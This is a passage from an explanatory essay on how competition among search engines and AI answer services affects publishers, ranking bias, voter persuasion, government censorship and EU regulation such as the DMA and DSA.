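Publishers can bargain only if they can refuse access to their content. Berjon thinks blocking crawlers worked as a sanction when several engines competed, but publishers lose more by blocking a crawler that a company uses for both conventional search and AI answers. Copilot, for example, uses Bing's crawler, so a publisher that wants to block Copilot must also leave Bing. None of the 20 publishers in the Tow Center's test had blocked that crawler. Blocking Google-Extended does not keep a publisher's content out of AI Overviews.

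Publishers' refusals to be crawled are also hard to enforce. CJR reports that Perplexity Pro correctly identified almost a third of 90 passages from publishers that blocked its crawler. Some services may have ignored the blocks, but they can also find copies on other sites. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* had blocked ChatGPT's crawler.

British and European authorities have begun to address the link between search and AI answers. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed rules that would let publishers keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews without leaving its conventional results. The European Commission had opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' work in AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The EU's 2019 copyright directive already lets publishers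 reserve their work from automated text and data mining, but lawmakers wrote it before AI answers existed.

A right to refuse would help most if many publishers used it. If one gardening magazine withdraws its article on lawn weeds, an AI service can use another magazine's article, and the first magazine gains nothing. If most reliable publishers withdrew together, search companies would have a stronger reason to pay them. Until the search companies paid, users would get answers based on the remaining pages, including pages written to sell weedkiller.

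## Who controls what people find when several services compete?

A dominant search company has four kinds of power over what people find. It decides which pages are easy to see, it can put its own products first, it can remove results when a government asks, and it can set conditions that websites have to accept. Competitors with their own indexes would weaken its control over which pages people see and over the conditions websites accept. They would do less to reduce self-promotion, because most companies have products of their own to promote. Competition also may not prevent government censorship. In China, the state controls search results even though several search engines compete there.

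Berjon regards ranking as an editorial decision and thinks leaving all of it to one company is "incompatible with democracy". With several engines, one company's bias or mistake affects fewer people, and a site that one engine excludes can still get visitors from the others. But more engines might not be safer, because regulators would have more companies to supervise and governments could pressure whichever was least able to resist. A few companies might also keep control by owning the indexes, language models or phones that the rest depend on.

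### Losing a place in the results

Suppose a gardening site gets 10,000 visitors a month from search, 9,000 of them from Google. If Google drops the site, the site loses 90% of its search visitors. If five independent engines each sent 2,000 visitors and one dropped the site, it would lose 20%, but it could survive while its owner complained.

This protection fails if the engines share an index. On June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, Bing's image search returned no results for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks. The results were missing even in the United States and other countries where no law required their removal, and Microsoft blamed human error. DuckDuckGo, which licensed results from Bing, had a similar problem, while Google still showed the photograph.

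Demotion is harder to detect than removal. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2025) examines "shadow banning", in which a social network quietly shows a post to fewer people. A search engine can do much the same to a website. The owner sees only a fall in visitors and cannot tell whether the engine demoted the site or a better page overtook it. Several independent engines would at least let the owner compare rankings. If the site fell sharply on one engine but kept its place on four others, the owner would have some evidence that the engine had changed rather than the site.

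Websites can also lose visitors because of Google's rules. Its "site reputation abuse" policy targets material from outside partners, such as pages of discount codes, that exploits the good ranking of the site hosting it. The Next Web (2026) reported complaints that the policy disproportionately affects news publishers, who often earn money from such pages. In May 2026 Google offered the European Commission changes to how it applies the policy to news sites. If five search engines were equally important to a publisher, it could ignore one engine's policy. But the other four would have the same reason to fight spam and might adopt similar rules, and the publisher would then have five versions to follow.

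### How far can rankings and AI answers change opinions?

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates, said whom they would vote for, looked through results on a mock search engine, and then chose again. Everyone could open the same pages, but the order favoured one candidate, the other, or neither.

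In the largest American experiment, which used candidates from an Australian election, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%. If 50 people in 100 supported that candidate beforehand, about 69 did afterwards. The effect was smaller in India, where participants chose between candidates they knew in a real campaign.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the American experiment in 2017 and found a shift of 39%. Warning people that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. The effect disappeared only when results favouring one candidate alternated with results favouring the other.

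These figures probably overstate what a search company could do in a real election. The participants knew little about the candidates and answered immediately after searching, whereas most voters already have opinions, get information from many places and have weeks to reconsider. The experiments also don't show that any company has deliberately biased its rankings.

AI answers may have more influence than rankings because the service chooses the words as well as the sources, but the best evidence comes from conversations with chatbots rather than searches. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in recent elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. The researchers had told the models to persuade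 people, which an ordinary search service does not do openly. The results therefore show what a model's owner could attempt, but are weak evidence about the effect of a normal AI answer.

A rough formula shows how competition would limit the damage from one biased service:

votes moved = service's share of searchers × share of voters open to persuasion × share of those who change their vote

Suppose one voter in ten is open to persuasion, and a biased ranking changes the vote of one in ten of those who see it. A service with 90% of searchers would change 0.9% of all votes, enough to decide a close election, while one with 20% would change 0.2%.

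If five services had different biases, their effects might partly cancel out. But all five could have the same bias, and then the effects would add up. Language models learn from much the same text, and in the audits described earlier they often gave similar answers from different sources. Competition would also not help someone who used only a biased service. Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found in 2024 that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched through a chatbot than through a conventional engine, and that this tendency was stronger when the chatbot's answers agreed with their opinion. Competition might let such users find the chatbot that agreed with them most.

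### Google's own services

The European Commission fined Google €460 million on July 23, 2026 for favouring its own services in search results. The DMA requires Google to share data and forbids it from ranking its own services above similar ones from other companies. The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists Google Maps and services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games.

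A search for a hotel shows what the Commission objected to. Google displayed an interactive map, a calendar and filters, with up to four offers underneath. A rival hotel site might get an enhanced box but had no map of its own on the page. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, the Commission asked three questions about each feature:

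- Is it a separate service from the search engine?
- Do other companies offer similar services that appear in the results?
- Does Google treat its own more favourably?

The main dispute was over the first question. Google argued that search results can take any form, including direct answers, and that only evidence about users could show that they saw a feature as a separate service. The Commission agreed that results can take any form but judged each feature by what it does. In its view, a feature that lets people compare and filter offers before buying does more than search the web, as does a solitaire game. It considered sports results separate because of their source. Google took them mainly from a few licensed suppliers, whereas a search engine draws, in principle, on all websites.

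This approach makes the rule easier to enforce, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm. It also means the decision is not evidence that users were getting worse answers about hotels or football.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to end the unequal treatment. Google could either give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove the extra prominence it gave its own. The fine was 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover of about €357 billion, and the law allowed up to 10%. The Commission treated the breach as serious but took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the act.

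The Commission could adopt a further decision penalising continued disobedience by up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The maximum would be about €49 million a day, which would exceed the original fine in ten days. Private lawsuits are another deterrent. Rijo notes that a Stockholm court had just awarded damages to Klarna, which runs a price comparison service, in a case that cost Google £950 million.

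### What changed on the page

On September 8 Google introduced a new layout in Europe. One specialised search engine, such as a hotel comparison site, now appears at the top, followed by two others with fewer details. Below them is a carousel of hotels, airlines or restaurants, without the real-time prices that Google used to show. Google's algorithm still decides the order, Reuters reported, so Google chooses which rivals get the extra space.

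Google's Nick Fox said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" and help online intermediaries but hurt local businesses. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an unnamed Google official called the changes the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's history. Stanciuc points out that all the figures behind the warning come from Google, so outsiders cannot check them.

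Google has also cited a survey of 5,000 European consumers, in which 60% said they had to search longer than before the DMA. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* describes the survey, which dates from 2025 or earlier and so cannot measure the effects of the new layout. It also relies on people's memories of how long searches used to take. Google may be right that a page without live prices is less useful, but the Commission did not order it to remove any feature, and Google could have kept the prices while treating rivals equally.

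Critics think the changes don't go far enough. *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes a comparison by a campaign group, the Initiative for Neutral Search. A search for "things to do in Brussels" put Google's own carousel of travel advertisements at the top in August 2024, and it still did on September 26, 2026, after the deadline. This single query doesn't settle whether the carousel breaks the order. When the Commission announced the fine, it was still assessing Google's proposals for shopping advertisements and sports results. The same day, industry groups wrote in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that how compliance would work in practice remained unresolved.

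More search companies would not necessarily have prevented the conduct, because each could favour its own shopping or travel service. The DMA's ban applies only to gatekeepers. OpenAI, for example, lets users buy some products inside ChatGPT and is free under this rule to recommend them ahead of others.

### The missing AI answers

The decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, although they occupy some of the most visible space in Google's results. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) mentions that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both features and that talks will continue. The €890 million includes a separate €430 million fine over Google's app store. The European Publishers Council takes these talks as confirmation that AI answers cannot be exempt from the rules on fair treatment.

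If an AI Overview is a separate service, Google may be favoring it over rival services, which the DMA prohibits. If it is just another form of search result, that prohibition doesn't prevent Google from putting it first. Google can argue that its AI answers are search results by citing the data-sharing order, which treats chatbots with web search as search engines.

The reasoning about sports results may not fit either, because AI Overviews use pages from Google's ordinary index. The Commission would have a stronger case where an AI answer lets people filter products and start a purchase. Rijo reports that a Frankfurt court has interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly, while acknowledging that the status of AI summaries is unsettled.

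### Orders from governments

China has several search engines, and the state controls what all of them may show. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied eight services that offer search in China, including Baidu, Sogou, Bing and the social network Weibo. It found more than 60,000 rules for removing some or all results for particular queries. Bing, the American competitor, did not give Chinese users a freer alternative. It had fewer rules than Baidu, but its political rules were broader and affected more results.

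Competition can make it harder for a company to resist government censorship. When Google stopped censoring its Chinese results in 2010 and left the mainland, the engines that remained were willing to comply. Google lost the market, and its refusal didn't make any page easier to find there.

In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia if the government made it pay news publishers. Microsoft promptly supported the law and offered Bing as a replacement, which weakened the threat. Having a second engine available gave an elected government more leverage over a dominant company, and it would do the same for a government that wanted to hide evidence of corruption.

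Small companies may be easier to pressure because they have fewer lawyers and may earn most of their income in one country. But a government that wants a page removed from ten independent engines has to persuade or compel all ten. More engines therefore offer the best protection when some are beyond the government's reach and people can still use them. China prevents this by blocking many foreign services.

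Language models can carry one country's censorship into another. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided subjects such as Tiananmen Square or repeated the Chinese government's positions on them. In 2025, Perplexity retrained R1 on about 300 sensitive topics and released its own version. It could do this because DeepSeek had published the model. A company that rents access to a closed model can change its instructions but has much less control over what the model has learned.

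Removing results can also protect people. Since a 2014 judgment by the EU's highest court, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to remove certain results for their names, for example because the information is out of date. When one engine dominates, a single successful request covers most searches, but with ten engines a person would have to make ten requests and might get different answers. That would burden someone who wants an old debt removed from the results, but it would also make it harder for a politician to hide something the public ought to know.

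### Who has to answer to regulators?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Google Search and Bing have had these duties since 2023. ChatGPT, which the European Commission added in August, must comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. There are now 28 designated services of all kinds, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

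A designated company must assess how its service could spread illegal content or harm elections, public security, children or fundamental rights, and reduce those risks. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026). The law does not prescribe how a service ranks results. The company writes its own risk assessment and pays for an independent audit, so the system depends a good deal on whether outsiders can find what the company left out.

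Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others, including those at non-profits, can collect publicly accessible data from the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using such a request for internal data to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors from news sites. Researchers will now be able to ask similar questions about the sources ChatGPT chooses. OpenAI will also have to publish a database of its advertisements, which could help show who is paying to reach its users.

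It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but many of its answers do not use the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a system related to search. Otherwise, the strict rules could cover ChatGPT's answer to a question about an election when it searches the web, but not when it answers the same question from training.

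The user threshold would become a bigger problem if search divided among many companies. Suppose 400 million Europeans each used one of ten equally popular services. Each service would have 40 million users, below the 45 million at which the strictest duties apply, so none would have those duties even though together they handled all searches. Many people use more than one service and would count towards each, so some services might still pass the threshold. Smaller search engines have general obligations under the act, as ChatGPT did before its designation, but these do not include the yearly risk assessment.

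The threshold of 45 million European users is reasonable, because audits that Google can easily afford might ruin a small search company. But it counts only a service's own users, not the other services that depend on its index, so a supplier such as Brave or Exa could affect answers in many chatbots while staying far below the threshold. Regulators could partly solve this by requiring large services to explain where their results come from and to assess the risks of relying on each supplier.

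The DMA also uses thresholds, which include company value or turnover as well as the number of users. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI might eventually become a gatekeeper, in which case a ban on self-preferencing could apply to ChatGPT too.

Rules for devices also matter, because the owner of a phone's operating system can steer people towards one service however many compete. On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU announced in *Google Android* (2026) that it had upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion for conditions that made phone makers install Google's search app and browser. The European Commission had adopted its decision in 2018, so the final ruling took eight years. The Commission's newer order on giving rival AI assistants access to Android sets out duties in advance, which should be faster if the order survives Google's appeal.

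### Neutrality, appeals and a public index

No ranking can be neutral in the sense of treating every page alike, because its purpose is to put some pages ahead of others. The European ban avoids this problem because it only requires comparing how Google treats its own services with how it treats similar ones from other companies. A rule requiring political balance would be much harder to write, since an official would have to decide which views were similar and what counted as equal treatment.

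In the United States, such a rule would also face a constitutional obstacle. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by pro-democracy activists who said that Baidu was hiding their work from American users. He held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered Baidu's choice of results much as it covers a newspaper's choice of articles. Where courts take this view, access to other search engines is a more realistic protection than a legal duty of balance.

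Appeals can help individual sites without anyone having to define a neutral ranking. New British rules require Google to reply substantively when a publisher asks it to reconsider a manual penalty, according to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search* (2026). Publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index also get an alternative dispute process. The rules give publishers no right to appeal against every fall in visitors or to demand their old position back. This limit seems sensible, because ranking changes affect many sites and one site's loss is usually another's gain. But a site that falls because of an automatic change may have no better remedy than before, and the rules apply only to Google.

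A publicly funded index, such as the Open Web Index, would give small engines a source of pages that no search company controls. Its operators could publish their reasons for excluding a site and let the owner challenge them. However, if many engines relied on the index, one wrongful exclusion would affect them all, as Bing's error affected DuckDuckGo. Governments that paid for the index might also try to influence it. The index would be safest if it supplemented commercial indexes and an independent body decided disputes.

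Berjon proposes that search engines send results to the browser as data instead of running their own pages, so that the same person would receive several rankings. The browser could merge results from several engines and order them as the user preferred, and nobody could pay to be the default. Users could pay for searches to replace the engines' lost advertising income, or the browser could show advertisements and give the engines part of the revenue.

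This could reduce the influence of any one ranking, roughly as alternating the results did in Epstein and Robertson's experiment. But it would also let browser companies decide how to merge the lists, and Google owns the most popular browser. Berjon would therefore legally require browsers to act in their users' interests, and regulators would have to enforce this against Google as well.
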